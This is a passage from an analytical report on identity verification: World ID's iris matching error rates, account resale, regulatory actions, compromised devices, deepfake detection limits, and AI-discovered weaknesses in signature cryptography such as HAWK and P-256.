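Bloemen and colleagues' baseline method gives each organisation two of the three pieces. That makes the calculation much faster, but any two organisations could pool their pieces and reconstruct every code. World needed speed because it wanted to check ten newcomers a second against tens of millions of codes. With eight powerful graphics processors at each organisation, the final system made 4.29 billion comparisons a second. If each angle counts as one comparison, checking one newcomer against eight billion people would take about two minutes.

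Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes a company statement that none of the three organisations is World or Tools for Humanity, and that they are "prohibited both technically and contractually" from accessing or sharing the data. The technical safeguards prevent any one organisation from accessing the data alone, but if two cooperated, only the contract would prohibit it.

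The published design also assumes that all three follow the procedure. If one cheated, it might alter the answer and cause the system to admit a duplicate or refuse an honest person. Bloemen and colleagues note that the method can be adapted to resist this.

*BioBind* (2026) points to a further gap: a private comparison doesn't by itself guarantee that the scan, the new database entry and the credential all belong to the same visit. An attacker who could swap his key for Marta's after the check would get the credential meant for her. If the system handled two requests from Marta at once, both might pass because neither was in the database yet. Splitting the codes doesn't help with either problem, so the surrounding software has to prevent both.

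### The arithmetic of uniqueness

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but enrolling in World ID takes one with every person already in the database, so even a tiny error rate adds up. If the comparisons are independent and each has probability p of falsely matching Marta to an enrolled person, she matches none of the N people enrolled with probability (1 − p)^N. The system therefore wrongly refuses her with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

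| False match probability per person | 17.5 million enrolled | 100 million | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1.7% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 in a trillion | 0.01% | 0.07% | About 5% |
| 1.3 in a trillion | 0.002% | 0.01% | About 1% |

If the false match rate, p, were one in a billion per comparison, World would wrongly turn away about five million people while enrolling 100 million. To keep the refusal rate near 1% with everyone on Earth enrolled, p would have to be about 1.3 in a trillion, and World would still have refused some 40 million people along the way.

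The middle row comes from a real system. India's identity authority tested its database in 2012, when it held 84 million people, and wrongly flagged 0.057% of newcomers as duplicates. That is about 7 in a trillion for each person already in the database. But India compares ten fingerprints as well as two irises, so irises alone might be less accurate.

Daugman had published a larger test in 2006. He compared 632,500 iris images from border checks in the United Arab Emirates with one another, about 200 billion pairs, and found no false matches when the limit for a match was strict enough. The test was too small to establish a rate of 1.3 in a trillion, because even if the true rate were 15 in a trillion, it would have had about a 5% chance of finding no false matches. Neither test used Orbs or World's software.

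It also matters whether a published error rate covers a comparison at one angle or at all 62. If a comparison at one angle wrongly finds a match one time in a billion, trying 62 angles could raise p to as much as 62 in a billion. At that rate, World would refuse almost every newcomer well before it reached 100 million users. The real increase would be smaller, since neighbouring angles give similar results.

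World could get a far lower false-match rate, p, by requiring both eyes to match before it refused anyone. If each eye falsely matched one time in ten million, independently of the other, both would match one time in 100 trillion. The system would then wrongly refuse fewer than 0.01% of newcomers, even with eight billion people enrolled. But someone who wanted a second credential would have to spoil the scan of only one eye. The check Bloemen and colleagues describe seems to treat a match on either eye as a duplicate, which catches more cheats but also wrongly refuses more newcomers.

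India's system missed 11 of about 31,000 known duplicates, or 0.035%. Most of those people had not been trying to deceive it, so the miss rate for determined cheats could be higher.

An honest person whom World refuses is in a difficult position. A bank could ask her for another document, but World has no name to look up. Its staff also can't compare photographs of her eyes with those of the person she was mistaken for, because World doesn't keep the photographs, to protect privacy.

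### Accounts for sale

In May 2023, before the official launch, journalists reported that sellers in China were offering verified accounts for about $30, using people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya to pass the scan. A buyer only needs someone else to stand in front of the Orb while it enrols the key on the buyer's phone. The scan succeeds because the eyes are real and new to the database. In 2024 Singapore's police were investigating seven people suspected of trading in Worldcoin accounts or tokens.

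At enrolment, World ID shows that a living person whose irises matched nobody already enrolled stood before a working Orb. A year later, it shows only that somebody controls the key enrolled at that Orb. The original person may have died, or may have sold, lent or lost the key. NIST requires identity providers to check a death register for dead holders, but World can't do this because it doesn't know holders' names.

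The company's answer is a face check, in which a service can ask the user for a selfie and the app compares it with the Orb's photograph stored on the phone. This stops a careless buyer, but it makes World ID depend on a selfie check, which has the usual weaknesses and is easier for AI to fake than enrolment at an Orb. The buyer owns the phone, may have pictures of the seller, and has all the time he needs to prepare a deepfake.

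Letting people replace their credential at an Orb is a better defence against sales, because a buyer can't be sure that the seller won't return and cancel the credential. It doesn't stop people from renting theirs out for an afternoon. World's plans for AI agents would further weaken the link between a credential and its owner, because an agent's proof shows that a person authorised it at some point, not that anyone is supervising the agent.

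### Payment, consent and the regulators

Much of the early enrolment was in poorer countries. In 2022 MIT Technology Review interviewed more than 35 people in six countries, including Indonesia and Kenya, and found that recruiters used misleading marketing, handed out cash and failed to get meaningful consent. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reports that critics saw the company as essentially bribing people to hand over biometric data. The company described the tokens as a reward "simply for being human".

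A $50 payment is a small bonus to a software engineer in Berlin but can be weeks of income to a casual worker in Nairobi. Data protection law in many countries requires consent to be freely given, and several authorities decided that paying people for scans undermined that consent.

| Authority | Action | Main ground | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | Temporary ban | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and no way to withdraw consent | The company agreed to stay out while Bavaria investigated |
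| Hong Kong, May 2024 | Order to stop scanning | Collecting face and iris images was unnecessary and excessive | Scanning there ended |
| South Korea, September 2024 | Fine of about 1.1 billion won | Failures over consent and transfers abroad | Scanning could continue with corrections |
| Bavaria, December 2024 | Order to delete some data and offer proper deletion | Earlier storage lacked a sufficient legal basis under EU law | The company appealed |
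| Brazil, January 2025 | Ban on paying for scans | Payment could interfere with free consent | The authority rejected an appeal |
| Kenya, May 2025 | High Court order to delete data | No proper impact assessment, and payment had induced consent | The company said it had deleted the data |

Bavaria's authority leads for the EU because the company's European base is there. Biometric Update reported that members of Kenya's parliament wanted proof of the deletion. In late 2025, authorities in the Philippines, Colombia and Thailand also ordered scanning to stop.

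In response, World introduced age checks and a way for people to have their iris codes deleted. Since March 2024 it has also left the images with the user, an arrangement it calls Personal Custody. According to the white paper, in a copy kept by WorldDAO, the user's device holds both the images and the iris code. The three organisations still need their pieces, though, to recognise Marta if she comes back.

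In its German appeal, the company argues that a code split into those pieces is anonymous, so EU data protection law doesn't apply to it. The argument is strong for any single organisation, whose pieces are indistinguishable from random numbers, but weaker for all three together, because they can still single out Marta among millions of people, as the system is meant to do.

A right to deletion also creates a problem for any system of this kind. If Marta could delete her code and enrol again the same day, she could rejoin a forum that had banned her as a new person. World made people wait six months for the deletion, which limits this abuse but doesn't prevent it.

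### If someone compromised an Orb or its maker

Each Orb signs its scans with a private key so that the rest of the system can verify that they came from a genuine device. A thief who extracted that key could enrol people who don't exist, without needing any eyes, real or fake. The uniqueness check only detects repeat enrolments, so it would approve a plausible random iris code, which matches nobody, as a new person.

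World might notice if one Orb suddenly enrolled thousands of people an hour, but a patient thief could keep to a busy Orb's normal pace. Enrolling one fake person a minute for eight hours a day would give him about 14,000 in a month. World could cancel every credential from that Orb if it had recorded which keys came from there, but honest people who had used it would have to enrol again. Browser makers faced the same choice over DigiNotar, and rejecting the false certificates meant rejecting its customers' genuine ones too.

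A dishonest or hacked maker would be worse, since it could give signing keys to Orbs that don't exist and use them to register invented people. Outside auditors would have trouble finding these people. Comparing the number of credentials with the number of iris codes wouldn't expose them, because each invented person would have a code. Auditors also couldn't phone a sample of holders, because nobody knows who the holders are.

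TechCrunch reported in 2023 that malware had stolen the passwords of several operators of the Orb, the device that scans irises for World ID. Their accounts had no second login factor at the time. The company behind World ID said the theft had exposed no users' personal data.

*The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends regular attempts to break into Orbs, vetting of the supply chain and oversight by several governments or international bodies. How much these safeguards matter depends on what World ID is used for. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* quotes the founders' hopes for global democratic processes and a basic income funded by AI. Each invented person would then have a vote or a payment, whereas a few thousand of them on a dating site would be a nuisance.

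World also has to stay in business for its credentials to remain useful. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reported job cuts in June, and a month later World Foundation raised $52.5 million, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

### Buterin's analysis

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, examined the system on its launch day in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). He identified four main risks: loss of privacy, too few Orbs for everyone to have access to one, control by one organisation, and attacks such as stealing phones or faking eyes. He was less critical of its privacy than many others were, arguing that special hardware can reveal less about its users than systems in which people vouch for their friends, because those systems may expose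 who knows whom.

Centralisation worried him more. Even if all the software were perfect and nobody controlled it, outsiders couldn't rule out a back door in an Orb that let its maker create as many fake identities as it liked. Having several independent manufacturers would reduce the damage any one of them could do.

Buterin thought none of the available methods was ideal. He suggested that biometrics could get a system started quickly, and that vouching might take over later, once enough people had joined for their connections to be hard to fake. Relying on vouching looks less safe if AI can befriend many people at once.

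In June 2025, in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, he objected to the goal itself. A strict limit of one account per person would prevent someone from having a second, anonymous account to criticise her employer. A government could also force her to hand over her secret key and then use it to find all her accounts, even if the cryptography hid them from everyone else.

A forum could answer the first objection by allowing each credential three pseudonyms instead of one. The second objection is harder to answer with a single credential. Buterin prefers many issuers and kinds of evidence, so that a few identities are easy to get but a thousand are very expensive. He thinks the danger is greatest if one system enrols nearly everybody, because websites could then require it.

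## Which defences held in these cases, and which are likely to last

The table compares nine failures. In two of them, eMudhra's keys and Estonia's identity cards, researchers found the weakness and no victims are known.

| Case | What someone forged or abused | Weak link | Who noticed, and when | Did AI matter? | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Certificates for Google and others | The issuer's network | A Gmail user, about 7 weeks after the first rogue certificate | No | Browsers dropped the issuer |
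| Estonian cards, 2017 | Nothing known, but 750,000 cards had weak keys | Software that made the keys | University researchers | No | Cardholders switched to another kind of signature |
| COVID certificates, 2021 | Signed records for invented people | Access to issuing systems | The public, about 4 months after launch | No evidence | Authorities blocked the codes |
| OnlyFake, to 2024 | Pictures of identity documents | Checks that rely on a photograph | A reporter, 2 or 3 years after sales began | A little: it made portraits and signatures | An arrest, though other sellers remain |
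| World ID accounts, 2023 | Genuine enrolments, sold to other people | The tie between a key and a person | Journalists, before the official launch | No | Partly, by selfie checks and re-enrolment |
| Arup, 2024 | A video meeting | Recognising colleagues by sight | The employee, about 2 weeks after the first transfer | Yes | Nothing, though a call-back would probably have exposed it |
| ABN AMRO, 2025 | Altered selfies | Face matching | A bank reviewer, after some months | It made the images, but hand editing might have worked too | The bank traced the other accounts |
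| Country domains, 2026 | Valid certificates for hijacked domains | Domain registries | Unclear, but issuers revoked the known Google certificates within a week | No evidence | Revocation and browser blocklists |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Nothing confirmed, but outsiders could work out eight keys | Key generation | A researcher, after 18 months | No evidence | Browsers blocked the keys |

Arup is the only case with good evidence that AI decided the outcome, but the table probably understates AI's role. Three of the failures happened before 2022, when generated faces and voices were much cruder. The table also can't include frauds that nobody noticed, such as an account opened with a deepfake and never questioned.

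Several of the checks worked as their designers intended. The certificate authorities correctly found that the hijackers controlled the .gh domains, and the Orbs correctly found that hired strangers had never enrolled. A more accurate version of either check would have produced the same result.

Outsiders noticed most of the failures. The main exceptions were those noticed by ABN AMRO's reviewer and the Arup employee, although DigiNotar's own daily test also found some of the rogue certificates nine days after the first was issued. Repair was quickest where an issuer or browser maker had something to cancel, which was not the case with OnlyFake's pictures because nobody had issued them.

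### What each defence depends on

AI can get better at imitating people and documents and at mathematics and programming, and each kind of improvement affects different defences. A flawless picture of a passport doesn't help anyone forge the signature on its chip, but a new mathematical shortcut might.

| Defence | Depends on | Effect of better fakes | Effect of AI that is better at code and mathematics |
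|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flaws in media | Fakes leaving traces | Weakens it directly | Little |
| Evidence from the device | A genuine camera and an untampered phone | Little | Attackers look for flaws in the phone |
| Data held by the issuer | Accurate records | Moves fraud towards real people's details | Attackers may break in and alter records |
| Signatures | Secret keys and hard mathematics | None | May weaken the mathematics |
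| Physical presence | The cost of turning up | Attackers hire people to attend | Little |
| Procedure, such as a call-back | Staff following it | Attackers try to talk staff out of it | Little |
| Public logs | Somebody reading them | None | Makes reading them easier |
| Revocation | Early discovery, and software that checks | None | More flaws that need a quick response |

If a phone's hardware certifies that video came from its camera, an attacker can't get a deepfake into the data stream just by improving it. He needs a flaw in the phone, and one flaw in a popular model might work against every bank that trusts it. Or he can point the real camera at a very good screen. The certification would be accurate, because the camera did record the picture, so the bank would still need liveness detection.

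Requiring people to appear in person makes each attempt more expensive. Sellers charged about $30 for a World ID account, so 100,000 accounts would cost an attacker about $3 million.

AI can produce a convincing excuse for every objection staff raise, so a call-back rule has to be one they can't waive.

Logs and revocation limit how long a fraud lasts, but neither stops it from starting. When someone opens a bank account in Anna's name, a notice goes to a validated address. This is the nearest thing to a public log for the account and, like the logs, it helps only if she reads it.

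### Is spotting fakes a losing race?

Detectors are trained on existing fakes, but the companies that build image models keep trying to remove the differences between generated pictures and photographs because customers want realistic pictures. An attacker can choose any model, including one released after the detector's last update. An attacker who gets a copy of the detector can also test fakes on it and send only those that pass.

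Software that detects face morphs can become much less reliable when forgers switch to a new generator. According to NIST's 2025 figures, a passport office that received 100 morphs and used the best single-image detection software could miss almost none if the software had trained on the forgers' program, but more than 60 if it hadn't.

Those figures cover still pictures of blended faces. In August 2025 there was no agreed way to measure performance on live deepfakes, according to George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2025), a job advertisement for a NIST project. The advertisement describes detection algorithms as "nascent" and likely to miss well-crafted deepfakes. People are no substitute, since they do only slightly better than chance in most experiments.

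The defenders' best reply is to combine detectors with other defences. The same NIST project assumes attackers will manage to inject video, and recommends using both injection defences and detection. Suppose device checks stop 90% of injected videos and a detector catches 40% of the rest, so 6% get through. If fakes improve until the detector catches none, the share that gets through rises to 10%. At a bank with only the detector, it would rise from 60% to 100%.

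Defenders also have some advantages in timing. A bank can ask for a random movement, which an attacker has only seconds to fake. It can also recheck old selfies with a newer detector and find accounts opened with fakes that the old one missed. But this requires the bank to keep its customers' pictures, which creates a privacy risk.

Comparing a face with a trusted earlier photo also holds up better against new software, because it relies on a difference between two people, which a morph can reduce but not remove.

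Detectors that judge a picture only by its appearance will probably miss the best fakes in the long run, because nothing requires a generated picture to differ from a photograph. They will still catch old and careless fakes, which may be most of them, but a bank shouldn't rely on a detector to stop a capable attacker.

### Why small error rates add up

The formula for World ID's false matches also gives a forger's chance of success over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

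Microblink's document check, the best overall in the DHS rally, accepted 0.88% of forgeries. At that rate, a forger who makes 100 attempts has about a 59% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9912^100).

| Attempts | Check accepts 0.1% of forgeries | 0.88% | 10% (NIST's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4% | 41% |
| 20 | 2% | 16% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
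| 500 | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Cheaper forgeries therefore matter even if they are no more likely to pass. At a pass rate of 0.88%, a forger needs about 114 attempts for each success. OnlyFake charged about $15 a picture, so if its pictures passed at that rate, each account would cost a customer about $1,700 in forgeries. At 15 cents a picture, it would cost about $17.

A bank that allows five attempts per applicant cuts the forger's chance to about 4%, but only if it can recognise him when he comes back, since he can easily use a new name. He can also make five attempts at each of 20 banks, which gives him 100 attempts and brings his chance back to 59%.

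Shared fraud signals address this. Suppose the 20 banks tell one another about every forgery they catch, and each catch gives them a 10% chance of recognising and blocking everything else from the same forger. The forger's chance of ever succeeding falls from 59% to about 8%, even though no bank has improved its document check.

Real attempts aren't independent. Faults shared by a batch of forgeries help the bank, but a forger who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. AI also lets him change the portrait, background and file data every time, so his attempts look unrelated. Signals that are harder for him to change, such as a working phone number or the account that receives the money, should stay useful for longer. The banks also need a way to correct false reports, or an honest person wrongly flagged by one bank could be shut out of all 20.

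### What AI has done to cryptography

Passport chips, digital wallets, personhood credentials, login keys and website certificates all use digital signatures. In 2026, AI began to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind this kind of cryptography.

The first warning involved HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that experts had studied HAWK for two years before an Anthropic model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in it. For the smallest test version, this cut the work of recovering a private key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. One server could then recover the key in under four hours, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). No production system was at risk. HAWK's designers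 confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on two standards NIST has already adopted, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. Both are "post-quantum", meaning they should resist future quantum computers, which could break the signatures in common use today. One paper described a better quantum attack on them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that this attack would still take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers supported the security of this family of methods.

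The next disclosure did concern cryptography in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, confirmed that while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are keeping their methods secret and say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

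### Is P-256 broken?

Neither statement names an algorithm, but several clues suggest P-256, a very common basis for signatures. A P-256 private key is a secret number. A computer gets the public key by adding a fixed point on a mathematical curve to itself that many times, which is quick with repeated doubling. Recovering the secret number from the public key takes about 2^128 steps with the best published general method, far more than any computer can manage.

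The NSA's guidance tells operators to look for any elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are two larger curves. The next day, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that on 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authority keys that use P-256. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda inferred from the guidance that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. According to Petersson's *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he didn't yet know the details.

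Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't call any of the listed methods broken. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each type, so leaving one out doesn't necessarily mean the agency considers it weak. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

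The experts spoke before the companies confirmed their findings, but a weakness isn't necessarily a usable attack. If someone reduced the work of breaking a P-256 key from 2^128 steps to 2^100, forgers still couldn't break one, though cryptographers would be alarmed. Outsiders can't tell how large the reduction is. Google's short deadline suggests that issuers shouldn't rely on P-256 for keys that must last for years.

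Other methods may not be safe for long either. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, though Valsorda thinks RSA and P-384 might work as a stopgap.

### What a broken curve would do to identity checks

*Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) found that 21 of the 24 unexpired root keys behind mobile driving licences use P-256. If a forger could work out the private key for one of these roots from its public key, he could sign licences for people who don't exist, without breaking into the licensing agency. Any bank that trusted the root and checked only the signature would accept them. A bank that also checked the agency's records would find no such licence, so that check is worth keeping even after licences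 carry signatures.

Root keys are especially exposed because everyone who checks a signature needs the public half. Anna's bank normally holds the public key for her login, so an attacker would first have to get that key. Petersson recommends planning the replacement of hardware keys rather than rushing it.

US phone companies also sign caller ID, and Hurst found P-256 in 16 of the 19 roots for that system. A forged signature could make a fraudster's call appear to come from a verified number. It wouldn't affect a call-back, because the employee dials the number herself.

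Two other defences would be weakened in less obvious ways. A certificate log's receipts are signatures, so a forger who could break both the logs' keys and a certificate authority's could attach false receipts to a certificate that appears in no log. The NSA's list of methods to look for also includes pairing-based cryptography, which some zero-knowledge proofs use. Being on the list doesn't mean that anyone has broken it. But if a forger could fake the proofs behind a personhood credential, he could invent members, and the credential's privacy protections would make them hard to find.

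### How quickly issuers can change signatures

A forged signature has to pass when someone checks it, unlike an encrypted message, which a spy can record now and read years later. An issuer is therefore safe if it changes signature methods before an attack becomes practical and relying parties stop accepting the old signatures. A forger could still use the old method at a bank that accepts both.

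Websites can change fairly quickly, because software requests and installs most of their certificates. Chrome is giving them about 15 weeks. A licensing agency can send a new credential to a phone, much as Estonia updated its cards over the internet. Passports are slower to change, because many last ten years and their holders can't update the chips at home.

Some systems need everyone to change together. Hurst explains that signed caller ID requires a P-256 signature on each call, so a phone company can't switch until the others can read the new kind of signature. Thiers (2026) argues in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* that login keys need changes to their hardware and to the certificates used to authenticate it, as well as new algorithms. Plans made before December may be out of date. The organisation that manages the top level of the domain name system still plans to create its first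 P-256 key on 30 April 2027, six weeks after Chrome's deadline.

Governments are further behind. *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reported in October that Congress's audit office had found 24 major agencies unprepared. An executive order from June gives organisations until 2031 to change the signatures on their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

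Post-quantum algorithms may need replacing too. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, but Anthropic said its November results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An issuer could hedge by signing each credential with two unrelated methods and having relying parties check both, so a forger would have to break both. It should also be able to swap algorithms quickly, as Estonia did with its cards. Sabin (2026) calls this ability cryptographic agility in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*.

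### Using AI to audit issuers

An attacker who can break into the issuer doesn't need new mathematics to forge credentials. The NSA and its partner agencies expect cybercriminals to use advanced AI, and want companies to strengthen their systems before that happens. AI that finds software flaws could help criminals break in faster or find issuing pages left open to the internet. Health authorities reportedly left such pages open for COVID certificates.

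Issuers can use the same abilities on their own systems. An outsider usually sees only a website and some public keys, while the issuer has the source code, the written procedures and a record of every order. Its AI can look for contradictions among them. At eMudhra, this kind of check might have found the flaw in the key ceremony's instructions, although testing the finished keys might have been enough.

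Public logs also let outsiders look for problems like the false Google certificates. A large company can pay someone to do this, while a small one could have an AI agent read the logs and ask the owner about anything unusual. That would make the logs useful to many domain owners who never look at them now.

Fixing a flaw is often harder than finding it. DigiNotar hadn't installed updates for publicly known flaws in its web servers. HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme because nobody depended on it. But the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are in systems people already use, so every affected issuer, phone and server will need a change, including some whose owners don't know what cryptography they contain.
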